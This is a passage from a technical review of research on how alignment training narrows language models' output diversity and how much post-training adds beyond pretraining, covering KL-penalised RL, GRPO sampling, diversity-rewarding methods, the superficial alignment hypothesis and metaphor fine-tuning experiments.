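The size of the effect is harder to judge. At *β* = 0.1, an *α* of 0.57 gives an exponent of 6.7, which would turn a ratio of ten to one into about five million to one. But the regression used the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For two answers of *n* tokens each, the exponent should therefore be 1 + *α*/(*βn*). With 100 tokens and *β* = 0.1, the exponent is 1.057, and ten to one becomes 11.4 to one. At *β* = 0.01, it is 1.57, and the ratio becomes 37 to one. For long answers,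 typicality bias therefore matters much less than the published formula implies unless *β* is very small. The correction disappears for a one-token answer, but ratings of ordinary assistant replies are weak evidence of whether people prefer familiar digits.

Better reward models would not remove the bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that a perfect estimate of raters' preferences would include their preference for conventional responses, and that collecting more ratings would not change this.

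*Verbalized Sampling*, by Zhang and colleagues, proposes a remedy of the same name that needs no training. The user asks for several answers with their probabilities, for example five jokes about coffee. If a collapsed model always gives the most probable response, a request for one joke produces the stock joke, but the most probable response to a request for five is a varied list. In creative writing, the method raised diversity to between 1.6 and 2.1 times the level of a plain request. Much of the gain may come from asking for a list. On poems, the paper reports average diversity scores of 11.4 for single requests, 18.3 for a plain list and 21.9 for a list with probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found the method about as good as asking for all the answers at once, and sometimes worse.

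The remedy would work whatever the cause of the collapse, so its success is not evidence that typicality bias in particular is responsible. It does show that tuned models can still produce many answers that a plain request does not bring out.

### Training without a KL penalty

Typicality bias cannot explain a loss of variety when the reward comes from an automatic check, since no one rates the answers. Developers who use such checks also often drop the KL penalty, and then the formula for the target no longer applies. If right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, the average reward is the probability of being right. Dymetman observes that if A and B are both right, a model that always gives A scores as well as one that divides its answers evenly between them. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that once all of a model's answers are right, the objective no longer pushes the model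 in any direction, so how it divides its answers among the right ones depends entirely on the path training took.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, work out that path for a simplified model with one adjustable number per outcome. Each outcome's probability is proportional to *e* raised to its number, and training adjusts the numbers in whatever direction increases the average reward fastest. The advantage of outcome *i*, written *aᵢ*, is its reward minus the model's current average. For any two outcomes,

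rate of change of log(*pᵢ*/*pⱼ*) = *pᵢaᵢ* − *pⱼaⱼ*

Each outcome's update is proportional to its probability. If A and B are both right, they have the same advantage, but A's update is ten times as large because the model gives A ten times as often. A's probability then rises further above B's, which makes A's next update larger still.

We can apply this equation to the earlier example, treating the wrong answers as a single outcome and stopping training when the model is right 99 per cent of the time. A KL penalty with *β* of about 0.25 would give the same accuracy.

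| Distribution | A | B | Wrong | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 10 |
| Target with a KL penalty | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 10 |
| Training without a penalty | 0.975 | 0.015 | 0.01 | 65 |

Without the penalty, B loses three quarters of its probability although it earns full reward every time the model gives it.

Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable. In this example the ratio does keep growing, but the growth slows because the advantages of A and B shrink as the wrong answers disappear. At 99.9 per cent accuracy the ratio is about 200 to one. If every possible answer earned the same reward, all the advantages would be zero and the probabilities would not change. They also describe a KL penalty as merely opposing the collapse, but the optimum derived above implies that with a penalty and enough ideal training, the ratio would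 return to ten to one.

Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, note that models usually stay close to where they started even without a penalty, because developers rarely train them to convergence. They therefore treat the formula with a penalty as a reasonable approximation.

Experiments suggest that the approximation can fail badly. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small Qwen2.5 model to give a random integer, either 1 or 2, rewarding both equally and using a KL penalty at several strengths. The ideal result would have kept the starting model's ratio between the two numbers, but all the runs except one ended up giving a single number, usually 1, which the starting model had favoured. The feedback that Sinha and colleagues describe is a likely reason, although their equation is for a much simpler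 model than a neural network.

Another reason, according to Dymetman, is that a network may be unable to represent the target. In his toy example, a model writes three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and a sequence is right if its first and last tokens match. Nine of the 27 sequences are right. The model has access only to the previous token, so it cannot check the first token when it chooses the last. It can still produce a right sequence by repeating one token throughout. With *β* at 0.2, training put 97 per cent of the probability on the three sequences that do this, and at 0.1 it put 97 per cent on just one of them. The filtered model would have been about as varied as a choice among seven equally likely sequences.

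The toy model could have come much closer to the filtered model only by being right less often, and at a low *β* accuracy outweighs everything else. The direction of the divergence does matter here, because minimising the forward KL divergence from the filtered model itself would penalise the toy model for leaving out right answers. Real language models can see all the earlier tokens, so nobody knows how much of their collapse has this cause.

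In some newer methods, the training target itself favours a narrower range of answers. In on-policy self-distillation, the model learns to match the probabilities of a copy of itself that has been given a correct answer. Nicolicioiu and colleagues show that this changes the ratio between the probabilities of equally correct answers, because those that resemble the given answer gain more. When the given answers are the model's own correct ones, they mostly resemble its common answers. On a graph path-finding task, a model trained this way did well on its first attempt but improved little with more attempts. It solved none of the problems in a harder set, where missing links blocked some of the routes.

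### Answers that training never samples

The equations so far assume that training averages over every possible answer, but in practice it uses samples. An answer with a probability of one in a million has about a 9.5 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 samples (1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^100,000). If it does not appear, training cannot reward it, however good it is. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) therefore compares models before and after RL by checking whether a limited number of samples from each contains a right answer.

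Sampling can also suppress answers that are much more common. The widely used method GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) samples a small group of answers to each prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average. Nicolicioiu and colleagues used groups of four in their graph task. A group of that size would miss answer B, which has a probability of 0.06, about 78 per cent of the time. If the group then contains both A and a wrong answer, the update makes A more likely and can make B less likely.

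*BroRL* (2025) simulated this effect with 128,000 tokens, 10,000 of them correct. With few samples per update, some correct tokens lost probability, while with very many samples all the correct tokens gained. More sampling does not fully prevent such losses, however, since B still falls from 6 to 1.5 per cent in the table above, which assumes exact updates.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that training with automatic checks is safest on problems the model already solves often, and that on problems it solves only occasionally, the training can destroy rare solutions that repeated sampling would have found. The paper recommends keeping the model close to its original distribution on those rarely solved problems.

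Even so, sampling is not an absolute limit on what RL can teach. All prompts share the same weights, so rewarding a method on an easy problem may make the model more likely to use it on a hard one, even if the method had never appeared in its samples for the hard problem.

### What the objective leaves to the starting model

The mathematics supports the selection view on one important point. When several answers earn the same reward, the objective does not rank them, so the ranking has to come from the starting model or chance. Typicality bias and the feedback in unpenalised training both increase the lead of whichever answer was ahead. This closely resembles the settling phase that Samanta and colleagues describe, in which later training sharpens a pattern left by SFT.

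But RL usually starts from the model that SFT produced, whose preferences may differ from the base model's. In three of the four models in the earlier table of random numbers, the favourite changed between the base and tuned versions. If RL rewards all valid numbers equally, it should change the favourite only by chance. The change must then have come from SFT, unequal rewards, sampling accidents or the different prompts that Ansari had to use. Training determined the number only if the cause was SFT or unequal rewards.

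Unequal rewards are a more serious limit on the selection view. With a low enough *β*, a small advantage in reward can make a rare answer the only one the model gives. The pretrained model could already give that answer, but it becomes dominant because of its reward rather than its earlier rank.

The objective view is also incomplete, because these formulas do not cover SFT, which has no reward, and Samanta and colleagues found convergence already at that stage. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* finds that SFT has no built-in tendency towards too little variety and can leave a model with too much or too little, depending on the model and the data.

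### Rewarding variety

If the objective causes the collapse, changing the objective should prevent it. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this with a method called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), which gives good answers a bonus for being rare. In each batch, the software picks the good answer *z* that the reference model finds most probable. For every answer whose reward reaches a chosen threshold, it replaces the reward with

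*R*(*z*) + *β* log(*q*(*z*)/*q*(*y*))

Substituting this into the formula for the target cancels *q*(*y*), making all the good answers equally likely. In the example with *β* at 0.25, A is the anchor and B receives a bonus of about 0.58, so the target gives each just under 50 per cent.

On the task of choosing 1 or 2, many MARA runs learned to give the two numbers almost equally often and still learned the required format. With the same model and range of penalties, the standard method nearly always collapsed onto one number. This is strong evidence that training need not collapse onto one of the equally rewarded answers, at least when there are only two.

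The results on open-ended requests are much less clear. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 model on real chat prompts with a learned reward model, then counted how many meaningfully different answers it gave in ten tries. The starting model averaged 4.0, two standard RL methods averaged 3.9 and 4.0, and the two versions of MARA averaged 4.1 and 4.6, with standard errors of about 0.25. Measured by embeddings, MARA's answers were no more varied than those from standard RL, and less varied than those from the starting model. In a search for drug-like molecules, MARA found 6,834 good candidates on one task, 4 per cent more than the 6,569 found by the usual method.

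The results may be weaker partly because MARA treats every distinct text as a separate answer. If one joke has a thousand good wordings and another has ten, making all the wordings equally likely still gives the first joke 99 per cent of the probability. Sinha and colleagues show a similar effect on a grid with two equally rewarded destinations, one reachable by 35 routes and the other by seven. After standard training, the model went to the first almost every time.

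Their own remedy divides each outcome's reward by the share of sampled responses that reached it, so an outcome reached by half the responses earns half as much as one reached by a quarter. Under ideal training, each outcome's probability becomes proportional to its original reward. They tested the remedy on puzzles with a known, finite set of valid solutions and measured how many of them the trained model could produce.

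| Puzzle | Standard GRPO | With rewards divided by frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs that fit a set of experiments | 16% | 44% |
| 3D structures that fit a view from above | 32% | 90% |
| Logical rules that fit a set of observations | 10% | 61% |

These gains are much larger than MARA's on open-ended requests, but it is easy to tell when two puzzle solutions are the same. To use the method for jokes or essays, developers would first have to decide which differences make two answers distinct.

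## The view that alignment training adds something of its own

SFT can teach a model answers it would almost never have given before, so alignment training may leave an assistant with preferences that no reasonable prompt would have drawn from the base model. Researchers who think it does have mostly argued against a popular idea from 2023, that alignment training changes little except style.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

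In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) named that idea the superficial alignment hypothesis. According to the hypothesis, "a model's knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and alignment teaches the model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". If so, a rather small set of examples should be enough to turn a base model into a good assistant.

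They tested this by fine-tuning Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on 1,000 examples, with no RL. Most came from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote 200 of the answers themselves. They chose varied prompts but kept the answers uniform in style. Crowd workers compared the fine-tuned model's answers to 300 prompts with those of other assistants available in April 2023. They rated its answer as good as GPT-4's or better in 43 per cent of cases, and as good as or better than that of text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, in 65 per cent. The same base model trained on 52,000 examples from another dataset did worse than the version trained on 1,000.

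Later that year, in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) skipped alignment training and instead gave base models a prompt with general instructions and three sample answers rewritten in the style of an assistant. In their ratings, strong base models with this prompt matched or beat the tuned versions.

They also compared Llama 2 with its chat version. They took the chat model's answers to 1,000 questions and checked how the base model ranked each token, given the text before it. The chat model's token was the base model's first choice 77.7 per cent of the time and among its top three 92.2 per cent of the time. The exceptions were mostly words such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry".

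These percentages make the two models look more alike than they are. At every position, the base model was continuing the chat model's text, which it might never have produced on its own. An answer of 100 tokens would still contain about eight that the base model ranked below third place, and the differences were largest near the start, where a few words can determine what kind of answer follows. The comparison also ignores variety, since a position counts as unchanged even if the base model gives its top-ranked word a probability of 20 per cent and the chat model gives the same word 99 per cent.

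### Gains that keep growing with more examples

Critics of the superficial alignment hypothesis tested it on tasks with right answers, where a pleasant style doesn't raise the score. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on increasing numbers of examples in maths, coding, instruction following and multi-step questions. Performance *P* grew with the number of examples *D* roughly as *P* ∝ *D*^(1/*b*), where *b* depends on the model and the task. If *b* were 5, ten times as many examples would multiply *P* by about 1.6.

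They then sorted the mistakes of Llama 3 models by type. Formatting mistakes had mostly stopped falling after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning and arithmetic mistakes kept falling up to the full training set of 7,500 maths problems. Ratings of chat answers can fail to reflect this improvement at all. The 8-billion-parameter model solved 14.7 per cent of the problems in GSM8K, a test of school maths, after training on the 1,000 LIMA examples, and 46.5 per cent after training on 1,000 maths examples. GPT-4o, acting as judge, nonetheless preferred the LIMA version's answers 84.4 per cent of the time and the maths version's 0.24 per cent.

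SFT can also add facts. Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned on 100 news events from after the model's pretraining data ended, then asked multi-step questions based on those events, such as naming the father of the artist with the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify. Accuracy rose from 12 to 37 per cent for the base model, and from 27 to 55 per cent for a version that had first been trained on multi-step questions.

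This refutes the claim that a model can learn nothing new after pretraining. Zhou and colleagues made the weaker claim that learning happens "almost entirely" in pretraining, and their critics left out the "almost" when restating it. The learning curves are also ambiguous, because a steady rise in accuracy can come from new skills, more reliable use of old ones, or both. If a base model solves a problem once in twenty attempts and the tuned model solves it every time, accuracy has risen from 5% to 100%, even though the base model could already produce the solution.

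Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, accepts much of the hypothesis but still calls it wrong. He compares a base model to the chassis of a Formula 1 car, which limits how much a team can improve the car over a season. On this "elicitation" view, most post-training amplifies useful behaviour that the base model already has. But he thinks the 2023 experiments taught people to see post-training as a matter of tone, when much larger gains were available. OLMoE, a small open model, went from an average of 35 to 48 on common benchmarks when its developers changed little besides the post-training.

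Lambert also points to the growing computing power that developers use for RL. DeepSeek used about 147,000 GPU hours on RL for its R1 model, about 5 per cent of the 2.8 million it had used for pretraining, and the share has grown since. He now expects the elicitation view to hold only for lighter post-training. But computing power is a poor measure of what training adds, because RL can use a lot of it to find and reinforce one useful habit. Whether long RL runs produce new skills is a separate dispute, with its own experiments.

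### Changing only the last layer

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of alignment is superficial. A language model's last step multiplies the numbers it has computed from the text so far by a large matrix, which gives a score for every possible next token. The researchers trained only a correction to this matrix in the Llama 2 base model, leaving the rest of the model unchanged, to match the chat version's output as closely as possible. They counted whatever this correction could reproduce as superficial. They also tested Lin and colleagues' prompt on the same models.

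| Test and model size | Base model | Base model with prompt | Base model with new last layer | Chat version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems solved, 7B | 3.7% | 4.9% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| Maths problems solved, 13B | 6.6% | 17.7% | 22.6% | 32.4% |
| True and informative answers, 7B | 34% | 41% | 66% | 68% |
| True and informative answers, 13B | 23% | 50% | 55% | 71% |
| Harmful answers to dangerous requests, 7B | 66% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
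| Harmful answers to dangerous requests, 13B | 80% | 5% | 0% | 0% |

Refusing dangerous requests fits the selection view well, since a prompt alone achieved nearly all of the change. Maths fits less well, because the new last layer gave only a little over half of the improvement, and the prompt gave 6 per cent in the smaller model and 43 per cent in the larger. In one example, the model with the new layer set out a sum about pastries step by step, as the chat version did, but then added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894 instead of 694. Chen and colleagues conclude that reasoning depends on deeper changes than a new last layer can supply.

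But the boundary they drew differs from the one between selecting a pattern and introducing one. The correction was trained to imitate the chat model, so even a perfect result would not show that a prompt could have produced the same answers. The correction was also large, with about 131 million matrix entries for the 7-billion-parameter model. And when it fails, the base model may still have the ability in its earlier layers, and a different prompt could bring it out.

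### Why SFT has no built-in tie to the base model

The loss that SFT minimises, for a prompt *x* and an example answer with tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, is

*L* = −Σ log *p*(*yₜ* | *x*, *y*₁ … *yₜ*₋₁)

where the sum is over the tokens of the answer and *p* is the probability that the model gives each one after the prompt and the tokens before it. Suppose the examples contain many answers to the same prompt, and let *d*(*y*) be the share of them that give answer *y*. The average loss is then

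−Σ *d*(*y*) log *p*(*y*) = *H*(*d*) + KL(*d* ‖ *p*)

The entropy *H*(*d*) depends only on the examples, so the SFT loss is lowest when the model's distribution equals theirs. The base model's distribution *q* does not appear in the loss, so ideal SFT would give the same result from any base model. In RL with a KL penalty, however, the target is *q*(*y*) multiplied by a factor for the reward, so an answer's original probability always affects it.

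In practice the base model matters because training starts from it and stops after a limited number of steps. We can measure the change training has to make in log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is zero when an answer has probability 0.5. Raising an answer's probability from 0.2 to 0.5 takes about 1.4 units, and raising it from one in a million to 0.5 takes about 13.8. The second answer starts out 200,000 times less likely but needs only about ten times the change in log-odds.

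SFT also pushes hardest on rare answers. Consider a toy model whose only parameter is the log-odds of one answer, which currently has probability *p*. Gradient descent on the SFT loss raises the log-odds at a rate of 1 − *p*. RL without a penalty, which rewards this answer with 1 and any other with 0, raises them at a rate of *p*(1 − *p*), which is close to zero when the answer is rare. Solving the two equations gives the training time each method needs to reach a probability of 0.5.

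| Starting probability | Log-odds to cover | Time with SFT | Time with RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 6.5 |
| One in a million | 13.8 | 14.8 | 1,000,000 |

SFT takes seven times as long to learn the rarer answer, and RL takes about 150,000 times as long. A rare answer can be easier still for SFT when it spans several tokens. If each of an answer's three tokens has a probability of one in a hundred, the whole answer has a probability of one in a million, but SFT moves all three tokens at once, and each has to move only about 5.9 units.

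A behaviour's rarity in the base model is therefore a modest obstacle to SFT when the examples specify the answer. When they don't, the model must generalise from examples about other things, and the base model has much more influence. Developers also use small learning rates and few passes over the data, which keeps the tuned model close to the base model. This helps explain why SFT can look like selection from existing behaviours on a task such as picking a digit, where the data give little guidance. However, Baldelli and colleagues could retrain the same sort of choice without much trouble.

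### Measuring what training adds in bits

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, blame much of the dispute on undefined words such as "knowledge" and "capabilities". They replace these with a measure of length. For a task *T* and a target score *δ*, the task complexity is

*C*(*T*, *δ*) = the length in bits of the shortest program that scores at least *δ* on *T*

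The conditional complexity *C*(*T*, *δ* | *θ*) is defined in the same way, except that the program can use a model's weights *θ* without counting them in its length. The difference between *C*(*T*, *δ*) and *C*(*T*, *δ* | *θ*) is the information that the model contains about the task. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that many useful tasks need a long program without a pretrained model but only a short one with it.

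Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues write working programs and use their lengths as upper limits. Each is a Python script with one of three attachments: a prompt, a set of training examples for fine-tuning the model, or the finished changes to the weights. They compress prompts and examples using the model's own predictions, so a text with probability *p* takes about −log₂ *p* bits. A token with a probability of 0.2 takes about 2.3 bits, and one with a probability of one in a million takes about 20.

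They applied this to SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, and to two sizes of Olmo 3. The checkpoints came from the end of the first stage of pretraining, before the later stages with more selective data. With no adaptation, these models solved 2.6 to 29.6 per cent of GSM8K maths problems.

| Pretrained model and task | Program length | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B, maths | 4,358 bits (545 bytes) | 72.2% |
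| Olmo 3 32B, maths | about 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes) | 78.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B, maths | about 5 million bits | 67.6%, its highest |
| SmolLM3 3B, maths | about 50 billion bits (6.2 gigabytes) | 58.4%, its highest |

The best program Vergara-Browne and colleagues could find for a randomly initialised Olmo 3 7B solved 1.1 per cent of the maths problems, so the ability to do the maths depended heavily on pretraining. After the developers' post-training, program length made little difference beyond about 10,000 bits, and SmolLM3's best score rose to 82.8 per cent. The researchers conclude that pretraining makes high scores possible and that post-training shortens the program needed to reach them. They note that the post-training data of both model families included the training sets for the maths and instruction-following tests, which may explain part of the change.

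The 6.2-gigabyte program is about the size of a 3-billion-parameter model with 16 bits per weight, so it probably contains a complete retrained copy of SmolLM3. Vergara-Browne and colleagues estimate that the maths dataset takes up only about 30 million bits, so a program that stored the data and repeated the training should be more than a thousand times shorter than one that stored the retrained model. They make the same objection to earlier work that estimated the information in fine-tuning at one bit per weight. For SmolLM3, then, the fall from 50 billion bits to 10,000 mostly reflects which programs they tried. The fall for Olmo 3 7B, from 5 million bits to 10,000, is more believable.

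### Their replies to the critics

Lambert and Raghavendra et al. both took the hypothesis to mean that performance should level off after a few examples. Vergara-Browne et al. reply that a task may need very little information for a good score and a great deal for an excellent one. Their results for the 32-billion-parameter model fit this pattern, since nearly 300 times as many bits raised its score by only six points.

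The answer is fair, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute. They set no limit on how short a program must be, or how high it must score, for adaptation to count as superficial, because they see no principled place to draw the line. Without such limits, critics who show that more data keep helping and supporters who show that a little data help a lot are describing the same curve.

They reply to Chen and colleagues that nothing justifies limiting superficial knowledge to what a new last layer can express. On Olmo 3 7B, that method produced longer and less accurate programs than the alternatives. This is a good objection to the definition, but it leaves open whether maths training changes how the model computes, because a short program can contain examples that change every layer.

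### What a short program proves

If a short program is enough to adapt a model to a complex skill, that is strong evidence that most of the skill was already in the model. The shortest programs in the study use prompts, so the 4,358-bit program very probably does too. The script accounts for 3,704 of those bits, which leaves about 650 bits, or 82 bytes, for the prompt. Nobody could fit instructions for solving thousands of maths problems into 82 bytes, so the base model must already have been able to solve them, and the prompt must have brought that ability out.

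The argument fails for simple preferences because they take so little information to specify. Specifying one favourite among the integers from 1 to 30 takes log₂ 30, or about 4.9 bits, whether or not the base model already favoured it. A complete distribution over the 30 numbers, in whole percentages, takes only about 96 bits. SFT could therefore give a model a new preference while adding almost nothing by this measure. So the small amount of information added does not show that an assistant's favourite number came from a seed distribution in the base model.

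A prompt that makes a base model produce the preference also doesn't show that the preference came from pretraining. A prompt that asks for 23 will produce 23, but the information came from the prompt. Task complexity could help because it counts every bit the prompt supplies. Researchers could look for the shortest prompt that makes a base model reproduce the tuned model's distribution of random numbers, and do the same for shuffled versions of that distribution. If the selection view is right, the real distribution should need a noticeably shorter prompt than the shuffled ones.

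### Reading out what the model already represents

Training might also leave a model's information unchanged but alter which answer it leads to. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared six base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters with their post-trained versions. He trained probes, simple classifiers that take a network's internal numbers as input, to test whether the models represented a fact. He then checked whether their answers agreed with it.

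In one test, models judged whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. Probes separated true from false perfectly in every base model, but several of the models answered badly. Laubrock scored the answers with *d*′, a measure from psychology that is zero at chance and negative when the judge tends to get true and false backwards. The Apertus 1.5 base model scored −0.88, which rose to 4.54, the highest possible score here, after SFT. OLMo 2 rose from 0.80 to 3.36. The base models of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 already answered perfectly.

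Post-training had the opposite effect when he asked the models whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Probes distinguished the two well, but the models' answers were often near or below chance, and post-training lowered *d*′ by an average of 0.34. For summaries of textbook chapters, most of the drop in OLMo 2 and Apertus happened during SFT.

Laubrock located these changes by building hybrids with the lower layers of one checkpoint and the upper layers of another. For the textbook summaries, replacing the first six layers of OLMo 2's base model with those of its SFT version was enough to spoil the judgment. The change in the judgments of negated statements depended on the middle layers. The hybrids sometimes scored higher or lower than both checkpoints they were built from, so they show only roughly where a change happens. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the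 idea that training only adjusts the final choice of words.

Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found that base and SFT versions had very similar internal representations through most of the network and differed most in the last layers. But the largest change is not necessarily the one that matters, since a small change in an early layer can have large effects in later ones. When they trained only the intermediate layers of OLMo 2 7B, it solved 37.5 per cent of the GSM8K problems, compared with 28 per cent when they applied the same method to all layers.

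Laubrock also varied the training data. He fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations. In some runs he added about 2,000 questions, with either correct or random labels, about whether a person or an AI had written a news article. The table shows the average *d*′ of the resulting models.

| Texts to judge | Conversations only | With correct labels | With random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
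| News articles left out of training | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.13 |
| Local newspaper | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.06 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.03 |
| Short chat messages | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.21 |

Training on correct labels greatly improved judgments of authorship for three kinds of text but worsened them for chat messages. Some features that mark AI writing in news mark human writing in chats. A probe fitted to news in the base model, before this training, made the same mistake, and its scores for individual chats correlated at 0.68 with the trained model's answers. Probes found the authorship information about equally well before and after training. The training examples had connected the answer to a signal that the base model already had, even where that signal was misleading.

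This result lies between selection and the teaching of new knowledge. The information came from pretraining, and the training examples determined how the model used it. Laubrock did not search for a prompt that would produce the same judgments from the base model, so one may exist. He did put up to 16 labelled examples in the prompts of several base and tuned models, and most improved modestly. The Gemma 3 4B base model, for instance, rose from −0.21 to 0.48 on the chats.

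The cause of the decline in the released models is still unknown. Laubrock searched the SFT data of OLMo 2 and Apertus and found thousands of requests to judge statements true or false, but none to judge whether an AI had written a text. That fits the pattern of improvement and decline. But when he trained on 20,000 ordinary conversations, about 2 per cent of OLMo 2's SFT data, the result did not reproduce the official model's decline. Finding the examples responsible would require training on more of the original data and removing parts of it in turn.

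## Whether the preferred answers are there before alignment training

The random-number experiments could only show probability moving among answers on a fixed list. Fortier and colleagues used open-ended requests, such as asking for a metaphor, and concluded that alignment training can reveal and amplify preferences from pretraining but cannot introduce new ones. The two studies are not independent, because Peter West worked on both. Unlike the random-number study, however, Fortier and colleagues' study changed the fine-tuning data to see whether the favourite answers changed too.

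### A hundred open-ended requests

The first experiment used 100 requests from *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), an earlier study of how similar different models' answers are. Each request has many good answers; one asks for three instrumental songs that suit a rainy night. Fortier and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each request from two sizes of Tulu 3 and two of Olmo 3, after SFT, DPO and RL, and averaged the cosine similarity between the answers' embeddings. Cosine similarity is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction and near zero for unrelated texts.

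| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |

They read these figures as showing strong convergence after SFT, with modest increases later. They also ranked the requests by how similar the answers were, and the order changed little from one stage to the next. The rank correlations were between 0.870 and 0.994, where 1 would mean an identical order.

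Answers that express different ideas can also score about 0.71. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) used the same embedding model on 50 of the same requests to compare such answers, such as one metaphor comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. The median similarity was 0.70 when a language model sorted the answers by idea and 0.72 when a clustering program did. Answers to unrelated requests scored about 0.11.

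By this standard, Tulu 3's answers after SFT were about as similar as answers with different ideas usually are, and nearly all the similarity above that level appeared with DPO. Olmo 3's answers were already clearly above that level after SFT. The comparison is rough because Schaeffer and colleagues pooled answers from 43 open models, but it leaves good evidence of early convergence only for Olmo 3.

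The ranking of requests may be stable simply because some requests, such as one for a sentence whose last word is "apple", limit the answers at every stage. The figures don't include base models, which need special prompts that would have confounded the comparison. This experiment can therefore show that convergence appears early in alignment training, but not that it was there before.

### Teaching a model only the form

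For the fine-tuning experiments, Fortier and colleagues trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 of the LIMA examples, none of which asks for a metaphor, and on 30 metaphors about other topics. Each metaphor had the form "[topic] is a [vehicle]", where the vehicle is the thing the topic is compared to. They left out the vehicles they wanted to study. After training, they sampled 100 metaphors on each of five topics.

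The model had favourites that did not appear in any of the added metaphors. It most often described time as a river, nostalgia as a photograph, doubt as a shadow and language as a map, but its metaphors for hope were more varied. When the 30 examples instead used the form "Like [vehicle], [topic] is", the model chose similar vehicles but favoured them less strongly.

This is good evidence for the selection view, because a sentence pattern does not contain the idea that time is a river. It does not isolate the base model completely, though, because Claude wrote the 30 metaphors, and the model may have picked up some of an assistant's manner from them along with the form.

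### Adding one new answer

In the next experiment, they added one more metaphor per topic, using the same request they later used for testing. Separate runs used the model's top-ranked vehicle, its second, its sixth, and an implausible one about food, as in "Time is a sandwich made in the morning and eaten at noon".

One training example of the favourite raised its share to between 48 and 92 per cent, depending on the topic. The sixth favourite reached only 1 to 12 per cent, and the model did not adopt the food vehicles. These runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. A repeat that trained all the weights gave the results below. The first column of percentages was calculated from the changes the paper reports.

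| Topic and favourite | Form only | One example of the favourite added | One food example added | Food vehicle's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time: river | 57% | 90% | 39% | 0% |
| Nostalgia: photograph | 79% | 75% | 32% | 0% |
| Doubt: shadow | 20% | 39% | 16% | 0% |
| Language: map | 31% | 59% | 18% | 0% |
| Hope: seed | 30% | 60% | 26% | 0% |

Fortier and colleagues conclude that convergence can be "amplified, but not introduced", but the food examples did affect the answers. After the model was trained on a comparison of nostalgia to a cupcake, it never mentioned cupcakes, but the share of answers using a photograph fell from 79 to 32 per cent. That drop is far larger than sampling error would produce, although some of it could come from variation between training runs. SFT examples may therefore change which answer a model prefers even when it doesn't copy them.

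The different results for common and rare vehicles could also arise without a barrier to new answers. One example raised the log-odds of river by 1.9, seed by 1.3, map by 1.2 and shadow by 0.9. If one example always added between one and two to the log-odds, a vehicle that starts at 1 per cent would end at 3 to 7 per cent, within the range for the sixth favourites. A vehicle that starts at one in a million would end below one in 100,000, and a sample of 100 metaphors would almost certainly not include it.

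A sampling cutoff at 90 per cent of cumulative probability made rare vehicles even harder to detect. A food vehicle could have become thousands of times more likely and still never have appeared.

### Five to seven copies

In the same paper, Fortier and colleagues repeated the sandwich metaphor in the training data, and the model did learn it with five to seven copies. One copy was enough for the river metaphor. They used the model from the 14th pass through the data, by which point an example added once had appeared 14 times and one added five to seven times had appeared 70 to 98 times.

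The paper's own results therefore contradict the claim that SFT cannot introduce a new answer. They support a weaker claim, that an answer the base model finds improbable needs several times as many examples. That fits the earlier log-odds calculation, in which SFT took about seven times as long to learn a one-in-a-million answer as a fairly common one. (Nobody has measured how improbable the sandwich was at the start, so the close match may be a coincidence.)

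Fortier and colleagues reply that even one copy is a strong intervention, because models converge on many answers that never occur in their alignment data. This is a reasonable argument against direct copying as the general cause. It does not rule out an indirect effect like that of the cupcake example, and they acknowledge not testing broader changes to the SFT data.

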